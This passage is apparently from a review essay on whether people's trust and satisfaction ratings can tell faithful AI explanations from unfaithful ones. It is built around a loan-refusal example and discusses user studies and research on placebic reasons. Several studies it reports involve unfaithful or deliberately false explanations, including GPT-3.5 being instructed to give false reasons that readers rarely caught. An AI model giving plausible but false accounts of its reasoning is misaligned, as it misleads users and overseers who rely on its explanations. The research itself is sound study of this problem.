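Scharowski and colleagues ran the strongest validation study of the group. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed answers from 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and rated the AI in each on the scale by Jian and colleagues. For each participant, the AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5000 and that the sky is brown, and the failing car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

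Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because they found correlations of about −0.95 between them. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70. In their data, a statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better than a one-factor model, though it still missed one of the usual benchmarks for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the five distrust items and the seven trust items separately, and never combining them. They concede that the split may partly reflect the wording, since all the distrust items are negative and people answer negative statements differently.

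Scoring trust and distrust separately is useful for evaluating explanations. A person may trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its scientific references, and a single score would make her seem to trust it moderately for both. An explanation that revealed a particular weakness might raise distrust for good reason while leaving trust in the rest of the system intact.

The scale separated the good AI from the bad by a wide margin. Possible scores run from 1 to 7:

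| AI in the video | Mean trust | Mean distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car, failure at crossing | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Whether the AI behaved well or failed accounted for about 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. This is good evidence that people's trust ratings respond to how well a system performs, at least when they can see it perform. The evidence available for the satisfaction scale is much weaker.

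However, any viewer could recognise the failures without help, since everyone knows that 50 is smaller than 5000. The study included no explanations, and no system that behaved well on screen but was untrustworthy in some less visible way. The loan applicant faces a system of that kind. She sees one refusal, which might well have been correct, and a reason that fits it.

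## Can people's ratings tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one?

The refused applicant cannot check her letter as easily as the viewers in Scharowski and colleagues' study could spot a chatbot's mistakes. A simple argument shows that no questionnaire, however well worded, would help someone in her position. The argument is sound but applies to fewer situations than it seems to, and in some experiments people did rate unfaithful explanations lower.

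### One letter from two banks

Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant. Bank A's model decides on income and Bank B's on postcode, but both banks send the same letter, which gives low income as the reason. Only Bank A's letter is faithful. If 1,000 similar applicants rated Bank A's letter and another 1,000 rated Bank B's, the average ratings would be the same apart from chance, because both groups would have read the same words about the same decision.

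More generally, a rating R depends on the explanation E, the outputs O that the rater has seen, and the rater U, including what she expects. The model M can affect the rating only by way of E and O:

P(R | E, O, U, M) = P(R | E, O, U)

Faithfulness, however, is a relation between E and M. If two models produce the same visible outputs and come with the same explanation, they must get the same expected rating, even if the explanation is faithful to only one of them. Rewording the items would not change this. An applicant asked to rate the statement "this letter gives the real reason" would give the same answer for both banks. A larger sample would only measure the same average more precisely.

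Jacovi and Goldberg argued differently for their rule against human judgement, and they drew two further consequences from it. First, researchers cannot ask people to label explanations as faithful or unfaithful and then use the labels to train or test a method. Second, researchers should not score explanations against the answers people consider correct, because those answers reflect what the model ought to do, and a faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case in that situation.

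The argument about the two banks requires models A and B to agree only on the cases that the rater has seen, and the applicant has seen only one. It is therefore compatible with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing faithfulness tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption concerns predictions on every possible input, and A and B would disagree about a well-paid engineer in a marked-down postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg left open whether the assumption is valid. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that it fails for language models, partly because the same model can answer the same input differently on different runs.

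Ratings can still be related to faithfulness across a whole set of explanations. Suppose that 100 letters look sensible and 100 look odd, and that 80 of the sensible letters and 40 of the odd ones are faithful. Applicants give every sensible letter a 4 and every odd letter a 2. The 120 faithful letters then average 3.33 and the 80 unfaithful ones 2.50, even though no applicant knows anything about the model. If the bank rewrote all 200 letters to look sensible without changing the reasons in them, every letter would get a 4 and the difference would disappear. So ratings carry information about faithfulness only to the extent that faithful explanations also look better, and a researcher cannot tell from the ratings whether they do.

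### When raters can catch an unfaithful explanation

The argument fails when the rater sees outputs on which the two models differ. Suppose a loan officer at Bank B reads a batch of letters together with the applications, and one letter gives low income as the reason for refusing an engineer who earns £90,000. The officer would rightly mark that letter down. He would have learned much less from a hundred refusals of poor applicants, because Bank A's model would have refused them too. A model's errors are often informative in the same way, because when an output is plainly wrong, a reader can ask whether the explanation identifies anything that might have caused the error.

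A rater who can probe the model, for example by resubmitting the application with a different postcode, does not have to wait for such a case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its definition on a similar idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. A rater who made such predictions and then saw the real outputs would have good grounds for her rating. Without seeing them, she might only become more confident, like the 28 participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

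Unfaithful explanations can also look absurd. If Bank B's letter had blamed the applicant's shoe size, she would have given it a low rating, which would have matched the letter's unfaithfulness. But she would have done so because shoe size is a silly reason to refuse a loan, without knowing that the model ignored it. If the model had picked up an accidental pattern involving shoe size, a faithful letter would have received the same low rating.

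Expertise helps raters detect unfaithful explanations only if the model reasons well, so expert raters are not a general exception. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because of its terminology, while a doctor recognises flawed reasoning in it. But the doctor is comparing the explanation with medical knowledge rather than with the model's reasoning. If the model reaches a wrong diagnosis through bad reasoning and the explanation reports that reasoning accurately, the doctor will rate a faithful explanation poorly.

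Even a rater's sense of what is plausible can change with what she reads. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. The ratings shifted with AI-written arguments for or against the answers, even though people hardly need an expert's help with such questions.

### Faithful highlights against random ones

Few experiments have varied faithfulness and measured the effect on ratings. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 comparative user studies from 2015 to 2019 in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*. Seventeen of the studies included explanations, but only two manipulated how faithful the explanations were. Most of the 21 measured trust in the model, and only three measured trust in the explanation.

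In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), participants played the administrator of a company's social media pages, whose job was to find offensive tweets. Of the 327 people who took part, 286 gave valid data. Each participant labelled 15 tweets by hand, then labelled the same 15 again with a classifier's verdict on the screen, believing that the second set was only "very similar" to the first. Finally, they filled in Körber's 19-item trust questionnaire and rated three statements about how well they understood the system.

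The nine conditions combined three classifiers with three kinds of explanation. The classifiers were a neural network with 97% accuracy, a simpler model deliberately degraded to 76%, and a copy of the neural network trained on reversed labels, which was right only 3% of the time. Each tweet was shown with highlights on the four words that had most influenced the classifier, with highlights on four random words, or with no highlights.

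Papenmeier and colleagues checked that the highlights differed in faithfulness by cutting every test tweet down to its four highlighted words and running the classifier again. With the highlights meant to be faithful, the classifiers gave the same label as before for 97% to 100% of tweets, compared with 72% to 77% for random highlights. Guessing would give about 50%, because half the tweets were offensive, so the random highlights still carried some information. Four words out of 14 or 15 will often include one that matters. In one of the ten sets of tweets, random highlights reproduced the 97% network's labels 93% of the time. The experiment therefore compared very faithful highlights with somewhat faithful ones, and may understate the effect of completely unfaithful ones.

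The researchers also looked at behaviour, measuring how often participants changed a correct label to the classifier's incorrect one. The table below shows these wrong switches as a share of the opportunities to make them.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Trust | Perceived understanding | Wrong switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.17 |
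| 97% | None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.06 |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.12 |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.13 |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 3.7 | 0.11 |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.09 |

For the 97% network, trust was the same with faithful and random highlights, and the difference of 0.2 in perceived understanding could easily be due to chance with about 32 people per condition. An evaluator with only those ratings would have concluded that four random words explain a neural network about as well as the four words that determined its output.

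With the 76% classifier, ratings did separate faithful from unfaithful explanations, as random highlights lowered trust by 0.4 and perceived understanding by 0.9. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people became more attentive because this classifier made three or four mistakes in every set of 15 tweets, and that faithful highlights gave at least some indication of why. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 3% network made far more errors and its users gave the same ratings to both kinds of highlights. Perhaps they had given up on the system and stopped looking at the highlighted words.

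The 76% result also has a simpler explanation. Most of the words that decide whether a classifier calls a tweet offensive are probably words that a person would pick too, while random highlights will often land on words like "the" or "with". So the faithful highlights were probably also more plausible, and participants may have reacted to that alone. Papenmeier and colleagues call the random highlights "nonsensical" and leave it to future research whether people would also accept unfaithful explanations that look meaningful, as the bank's letter does.

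The classifier's accuracy affected perceived understanding more than the faithfulness of its explanations did. The 97% and 3% networks had equally faithful highlights, but average perceived understanding was 3.9 for the 97% network and 2.5 for the 3% network. Participants also rated the 3% network as less predictable (2.0 against 3.0), although it always gave the opposite label to the 97% network and so was equally predictable. Perceived understanding of the 97% network was highest among participants who saw no explanation.

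The behavioural results differ from the trust ratings. With the 97% network, people followed the classifier into an error about twice as often with faithful highlights as with random ones, and six times as often as with none (roughly 11, 5 and 2 people). Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that the truthfulness of the highlights influenced behaviour even where stated trust stayed the same. This is weak evidence, because the classifier was right so often that each person had only one chance to switch to a wrong answer. The researchers call the behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable, and say the measure needs validation. Later researchers cite a 2022 follow-up by Papenmeier's group, among other work, for the finding that stated trust can be a poor predictor of actual reliance.

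Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't favor faithful explanations. A highlighted swear word in a harmless tweet could easily persuade someone that the tweet is offensive, even when the highlight is faithful. With the 76% classifier, random highlights may even have helped. When participants had at first made the same mistake as the classifier, they corrected it in 19% of cases with random highlights, compared with 9% with faithful highlights and 5% with none.

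### Sensible-looking explanations and true ones

A researcher can test whether people react to how sensible an explanation looks by varying its appearance and leaving faithfulness out. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) did this with 60 students and pictures of cats and dogs. The classifier was simulated, so it had no reasoning for an explanation to match. The researchers decided in advance which pictures it would get wrong and drew the explanations by hand as red boxes. Meaningful boxes covered eyes, ears, snouts or paws, while meaningless ones covered background or nondescript patches of fur. Fourteen people rated the boxes beforehand, and the researchers revised or dropped any box for which fewer than 80% of the ratings matched the intended category.

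Each student reviewed 40 pictures with the classifier's labels, which were right either 95% or 70% of the time, and then predicted whether it would classify each of 50 new pictures correctly. Students who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more failures than those who had seen meaningful boxes or none, although the classifier's record was the same. When the researchers asked for a direct estimate of accuracy, students who had seen meaningless boxes again gave the lowest figures, but only the difference from the group without boxes was significant. Showing meaningful boxes had no benefit over showing none.

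During the review, students with boxes also answered "How well does the highlighted area explain the computer's answer?", which seems to be a question about faithfulness. They rated meaningful boxes much higher than meaningless ones, though no computer had used either region. With ten students in each condition, the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists. People will answer a question about the model's reasons by judging whether those reasons would be good ones.

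Nourani and colleagues note that meaningless boxes are not necessarily wrong about a model, because a real classifier might rely on a patch of grass. A faithful explanation of such a classifier would lower people's opinion of it, often deservedly, since a classifier that recognises dogs by the lawn will fail indoors. But the low rating would be misleading if it were taken as a measure of the explanation's faithfulness.

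Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) ran another experiment, using a system for querying videos. Users performed worse and agreed with the system less when they saw low-veracity explanations than when they saw accurate ones or none. So poor explanations can change what people do as well as what they report. Someone who can watch the footage can check the explanation against it, but the loan applicant has no similar way to check.

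Researchers can test this more directly with written explanations, by telling the model to lie. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being a news reporter whose AI assistant, the language model GPT-3.5, proposes headlines. The assistant responded in 11 styles. In some, it explained its choice before or after giving the headline. In others, the researchers had instructed it to give a completely false explanation that differed from its real reasoning.

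Participants first rated each response separately on whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. The response style made no significant difference to any of the three ratings (p = 0.86, 0.92 and 0.60), which all averaged close to 4 out of 5. When participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, they placed the false explanations significantly lower. The researchers conclude that people may notice misleading replies when they can compare them but are poor at catching deception in an isolated reply, which is how people usually see AI responses.

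The rankings are weaker evidence that people can detect lies than this suggests. Nobody checked that the supposedly true explanations were true, which Sharma and colleagues name as a key limitation. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. If this is right, telling the model to lie changed its explanation but did not necessarily make it less faithful than the model's ordinary one. In one of the false conditions, the model also justified its headline by citing randomly chosen earlier articles. Participants who commented on the responses named irrelevant information as a reason for distrust, and they could have noticed the irrelevance without knowing how the model had chosen the headline.

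Comparing explanations helps a reader pick the one that looks better. If the refused applicant could see one letter that gave her income as the reason and another that gave her postcode, she might well choose the one about income, since people expect banks to look at income.

### Asking readers how the reasoning works

People might do better with a question focused on the model's process. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tried this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using the reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote while solving simple school mathematics problems. They tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentence in a text a later one depended on, and did not collect ratings of the texts.

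To establish the right answers, the researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target sentence again. If the target's meaning changed, it depended on the removed sentence. They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each listed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had changed the target's meaning when removed, and showed how the target would begin without that sentence. The 80 participants all had degrees and English as their first language, and could earn a bonus for scoring well.

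The participants got 29% right, where guessing would give 25%. The best participant got 48%. A background in science or technology made no difference, nor did familiarity with AI reasoning texts, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. On half the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40% of these questions (the paper's abstract gives 42%). So agreement among readers would be a poor guide to whether they had understood the model.

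Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well they expected to do. These ratings had no significant relation to their scores (ρ = −0.087, p = 0.44). This directly compares people's self-assessment with a test of what they understood about the model's process, although the self-assessment was a single question and not a satisfaction scale.

One question shows why the test is so hard. The problem is about a runner who does 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably choose an earlier sentence in the reasoning that repeats the figure from the problem. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model wrote a different sentence instead of the target.

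The example also raises a doubt about the test, because the figure of 60 metres appears in the problem itself and the model could still use it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. A sentence can contribute to the next step and still count as irrelevant if its information is available elsewhere. The questions are also about what the model would write next, which depends partly on phrasing and order, so a reader who followed the arithmetic correctly might get many of them wrong. The low scores therefore do not prove that people misunderstand how a model reaches its answer, but they do show that readers can have little idea what would happen if part of a text were missing, even when it reads like an orderly account of a process.

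Participants got 37.8% of the questions right for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B. With 80 participants, the Qwen score is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be chance, so something in those questions led readers to the wrong sentences. For DeepSeek-R1, ordinary reading habits helped somewhat. If this difference holds beyond the 50 questions, a natural reading of the text is a better guide to some models than to others, and readers would not know which kind of model they were dealing with.

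### How often plausibility and faithfulness go together

Raters in these experiments seem to respond to whether an explanation looks sensible and whether the outputs look right, and they mark down an unfaithful explanation when it fails on one of those counts. None of the experiments found lower ratings for an unfaithful explanation that looked just as sensible as a faithful one. Unfaithful explanations do sometimes get lower ratings, as the random highlights on the 76% classifier did. But the value of ratings as evidence of faithfulness depends on how often faithful explanations are also the plausible ones, and there is little data on that.

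One approach is to compare people's ratings with measures that a computer can calculate. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 167 people rated 85 counterfactual explanations of models that judged whether a mushroom was poisonous, how overweight a person was or whether a patient had heart disease. One explanation might be that the model would have called a mushroom edible if certain features had been different. Participants rated each explanation for accuracy of the prediction, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. As in the questionnaire studies described earlier, the five ratings tended to rise and fall together (alpha = 0.88), and the researchers averaged them into one score.

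Most of the seven computed measures, such as how many features the counterfactual changes and how far it moves from the original case, have little to do with faithfulness. The most relevant to faithfulness is "completeness", which is based on the five features that mattered most to the model according to SHAP, a widely used attribution method. Completeness is the share of those features' total weight that belongs to features the counterfactual changed. Across all 85 explanations, it had almost no correlation with the average rating (between -0.1 and 0.1). The only significant correlation was 0.31, for a measure of how much closer the altered case is to other members of its new class than to members of any other class.

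Combining the measures hardly helped to predict ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with several prediction methods, and most of the resulting models did worse than guessing the average rating. For the heart-disease explanations, the best combination accounted for about a third of the variation in satisfaction.

The study did not directly test whether ratings miss faithfulness. The researchers used only counterfactuals that did change the model's output, so participants never saw a false statement about the model. Completeness also compares one explanation with another, SHAP's weights, which may themselves be inaccurate. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. For the obesity data, completeness did correlate with several ratings, but the direction is uncertain because 1 was the most favourable answer and the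 paper does not state whether the researchers reversed the scale before calculating the correlations.

Shanklin and colleagues showed that measures of faithfulness can contradict each other, and when they do, ratings cannot agree with all of them. In studies of this design, a weak correlation between ratings and a single measure may therefore reflect the choice of measure as much as the raters' mistakes. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that deletion tests are especially unreliable for language models, which may still label a review as positive after the tester has removed every word that expresses an opinion.

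Some studies have found that more plausible explanations also tend to be more faithful. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), explanations that scored higher on plausibility tended to score higher on a measure of faithfulness taken from the model's internals. However, GPT-4o gave the plausibility scores, judging six aspects such as clarity and sufficiency drawn from Hoffman and colleagues' work, so the result doesn't show whether human ratings track faithfulness. The researchers also urge caution because the sample was small. Larger models tended to produce the better explanations, which suggests a common cause, since a more capable model may both write more clearly and describe its own behaviour more accurately.

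*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation but also shows its limits. Researchers asked language models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, and counted an edit as faithful if the decision did change. Larger models produced more faithful edits, which were also closer to the evidence that people had marked as relevant. But when the prompt guided the models with rationales, the edits became smaller and closer to human reasoning but less faithful. If people prefer explanations that resemble their own reasoning, their ratings would have favored the more faithful explanations in the comparison between small and large models, but the less faithful ones in the comparison between prompts.

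## Why do empty or wrong explanations satisfy people?

The refused applicant feels that her letter explains the decision, although it names a factor the model did not use. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several mechanisms that could produce this feeling, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Placebic reasons

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no new information. The idea comes from an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter waited in a university library until someone was about to use the photocopier, then asked to go first. The experimenter always said how many pages they had to copy, and gave either no reason, an empty reason or a proper one. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if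 they had more. The table shows the share of the 120 people who agreed.

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the proper one when the favour was small. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to any request that comes with a reason, without taking in what the reason is. For a large favour, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to start paying attention once agreeing became inconvenient.

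The evidence is much weaker than the study's fame suggests. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people, so the rise from 60% to 93% was from 9 people to 14. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that this 33-point difference has a standard error of 14 points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The contrast between small and large favours is even less certain, with a standard error of 19 points. When Gelman combined the two kinds of favour, agreement was 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the proper one. Writers of popular accounts often leave out the large favours and claim that any reason works as well as a good one.

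Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more studies at photocopiers and did not reproduce the result. People responded to the content of a reason. Fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Her replication was partial, since she changed some of the wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the one that made the original study famous.

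The photocopier study is poor evidence that empty explanations satisfy people, because it measured compliance, and a person may let a stranger go first out of politeness while thinking the reason is silly. It did give later researchers the useful method of comparing an explanation with an empty one of similar form. Comparing an explanation with no explanation cannot separate the effect of its content from the effect of being told something.

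### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the mechanisms of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
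3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

In several variations of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after writing explanations than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Later researchers found the illusion in children, and in experts as well as novices.

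One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. The person wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. People could make the same mistake with the first item of the satisfaction scale, which is about understanding how the tool works. The applicant could agree with it because she thinks she knows what to do next, which is to earn more. The questionnaire doesn't require her to write out the steps from her application to the refusal, so she may not notice that she can't.

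Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated knowledge they already had, whereas the applicant rates what she has just read. The illusion could be stronger for her. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that it may grow when people can easily get answers from a search engine or an AI, especially if they defer to the source and mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The prediction is reasonable, but Rozenblit and Keil's experiments did not test it.

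### The sense of understanding

A good explanation usually gives people a feeling of understanding. *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) argues that this feeling is a poor guide to whether the explanation is true. Galen presumably had it when he attributed melancholy to black bile, as did the alchemists when they explained their results. Trout thinks the feeling is especially harmful because people stop looking for other explanations once they have it.

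He attributes much of the feeling to two well-documented biases. The first is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, people named the more frequent cause of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they set the odds at 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. The second is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to the rest. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias.

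The refused applicant also learns the outcome before she reads the reason. Once she knows that the bank refused her, her low income may make the refusal look inevitable. But she knew her income when she applied, and presumably thought she had a fair chance.

Trout borrows a related example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Investigators of a plane crash may find that the crew was tired, the weather was bad and someone misunderstood a radio message. These factors make a convincing story, but nobody could have predicted the crash from them, because they are also present on many flights that land safely. An explanation can feel complete even though the causes it lists usually lead to a different outcome.

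Participants in the two experiments did not rate explanations, so Trout is inferring that biases in recalling predictions and answering factual questions also affect judgements of explanations. This is plausible, but the experiments do not show how large the effect is. Trout does not hold that the feeling is always misleading. Darwin found natural selection a satisfying explanation, and he was right. In Trout's view, the feeling is a valid cue only when the explanation is accurate, so it cannot serve as an independent check of accuracy. The philosopher Henk de Regt read him as dismissing understanding altogether. Trout rejected this as a fundamental misinterpretation in his reply, *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*.

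### A false explanation that satisfied as well as a true one

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested wrong explanations much more directly, although their subject was physics. They made two short videos about force. In the correct one, force makes an object accelerate. In the false one, a moving object has force stored in it and stops when the force runs out. This common misconception fits everyday experience, since a bicycle does slow down when the rider stops pedalling. The videos had the same narrator, animation style and golf ball example, and differed in length by only 11 seconds.

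The 149 participants were trainee primary-school teachers in Germany, most of whom had studied little physics. Each watched one video and answered ten items about whether it was correct and easy to follow, whether they now understood force, and whether they needed further teaching. They also took a test before and after the video, with separate scores for scientifically correct answers and for answers based on the misconception.

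| Measure | False video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of understanding (1 = strongest, 5 = weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Correct knowledge (0 to 1), before and after | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.63 |
| Misconceptions (0 to 1), before and after | 0.34, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.35 |

People who saw the false video learned the misconception and were about as convinced that they understood force as people who saw the correct video. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected viewers of the false video to be more convinced, because it agrees with experience, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.57). Given the number of participants and the spread of their answers, any real difference is probably smaller than about 0.2 points on the five-point scale.

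This experiment comes closest of those described so far to comparing a true explanation with an equally sensible false one. Participants may have been too trusting because a university study showed them the videos. But ratings can be just as high outside the laboratory. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer mention a German YouTube video that had 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes in June 2021, although its examples suggest that force can be stored in a body. The false statements in these videos were about the world, so a physicist would have recognised them at once, whereas no banker could do that with the loan letter.

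### Simple and selective explanations

People also prefer some forms of explanation to others. According to Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations*, explanations fit new information into what a person already believes in a way that helps the person generalise. In experiments Lombrozo published in 2007, people preferred simpler explanations, meaning those with fewer causes, and needed disproportionately strong evidence before they would choose a more complex one that was more likely to be true. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that simplistic explanations also make psychologists feel that they understand complex phenomena.

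Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social science of explanation, which has strongly influenced explainable AI, adds that people expect explanations to be selective. They want one or two causes that show why this happened rather than something else, not the full causal history.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that explanations are always incomplete, because an event usually depends on several causes and on background conditions. An explanation therefore has to select some causes and omit others, and the causes a person would select may not be the ones that most affected the model's output.

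A real lending model would be messier than one that looks only at postcodes. Suppose that it adds up points and refuses anyone who scores more than 100. The applicant's score is made up as follows:

| Input | Points towards refusal |
|---|---|
| Postcode | 35 |
| Under a year at her address, combined with a prepaid phone | 25 |
| Application sent after midnight | 15 |
| Income | 3 |
| 34 other inputs, one point each | 34 |
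| Total | 112 |

The most faithful letter would list all 38 contributions, but it would be tedious to read and would seem strange, because no loan officer cares what time an application arrived. A letter that mentioned only her postcode would be short and true, but it would leave out two other decisive factors. Without the points for her phone and address, or without those for the late hour, her total would have fallen below 100 and the bank would have approved her application. A letter that mentioned only her income would be the easiest to accept. Her income did add three points to the total, but the bank would still have refused her without them.

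A shorter letter is therefore somewhat less faithful, and much less so when the writer chooses causes because they are familiar rather than because they weighed heavily in the decision. Readers probably give higher satisfaction ratings to a letter that names a familiar cause. They may not always rate the shorter letter higher, because the satisfaction scale has items on detail and completeness, and some readers might give the full list high marks on those. How often satisfaction and faithfulness conflict depends on the model. If it had given income 35 points and the postcode 3, the most natural letter would also have named the heaviest factor.

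### Placebic explanations from AI systems

In 2019 Eiband and colleagues applied the photocopier idea to a prototype app that recommended food. Users trusted the app more when it explained its recommendation, and placebic explanations raised trust about as much as real ones. Perceived understanding followed a similar pattern. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) note in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that the study was small, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for the real explanations.

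Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises several. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave a placebic explanation than when it gave none. Bingjie Liu found that placebic explanations raised trust when people thought they came from a human, but not from a machine. Lee and colleagues studied online comment moderation and found that empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. Perhaps people assume that a human who gives an empty reason has a better one in mind, but are less willing to assume this of software.

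In 2021, Chromik and colleagues reported an AI version of the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants saw explanations of individual outputs, which were not enough to show how the system worked in general, and rated their own understanding. Their ratings fell after they took a test of that understanding, so the initial ratings were probably too high, especially among people who did not know the subject. An evaluator who collects ratings before a test will therefore tend to get higher scores than one who collects them afterwards, even if the explanations are identical.

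### The Social Security study

Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran two experiments that combined ratings with a test of what people had learned. In the larger one, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction*, participants chose the age, from 62 to 70, at which a fictional person should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Starting later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends on how long the person will live. For married couples, it can also depend on the difference between the spouses' pensions. An online calculator supplied the correct answers.

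The researchers divided 189 people equally among three groups. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the correct filing ages after each one. One group saw only these answers, while the other two also saw messages that the researchers had written and attributed to an "AI agent". For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic message said that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", which repeats the answer. The informative message, which the researchers call actionable, said "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later" and explained that filing later increases the monthly payments.

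All participants then worked through ten new scenarios without help and earned a bonus for accuracy. Their average errors, in years per choice, were:

| Group | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People given informative explanations did better on the test than people given placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over people given no explanation was less clear, since it was significant for the bonus (p = 0.036) but not for the error (p = 0.073). The placebic group did about as well as the group without explanations. Even with informative explanations, people missed the best age by two and a half years on average, so the benefit was modest.

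After the test, participants rated nine statements on a 7-point scale. Three were about how well the practice had prepared them, three about satisfaction with the agent, and three about the "explanatory power" of its messages, such as whether they gave helpful insight. For each rating, the researchers tested whether the placebic and informative groups differed, and whether any difference was within half a point, which they counted as equivalent.

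| Rating | Did the groups differ? | Were they equivalent? | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice | No (p = 0.45) | Not shown (p = 0.25) | −0.39 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | No (p = 0.84) | Yes (p = 0.048) | −0.07, not significant |
| Explanatory power | No (p = 0.09) | Not shown (p = 0.42) | −0.32 |

Shymanski and colleagues emphasise the middle row, where people were equally satisfied with an agent that had taught them something and one that had taught them nothing. The result is only just significant, and would not have been with a margin slightly stricter than half a point. Also, only one of the rating's three statements is about satisfaction with the explanations. The other two are about whether the participant enjoyed the agent and the collaboration, and an agent can be equally pleasant whether or not its messages are informative.

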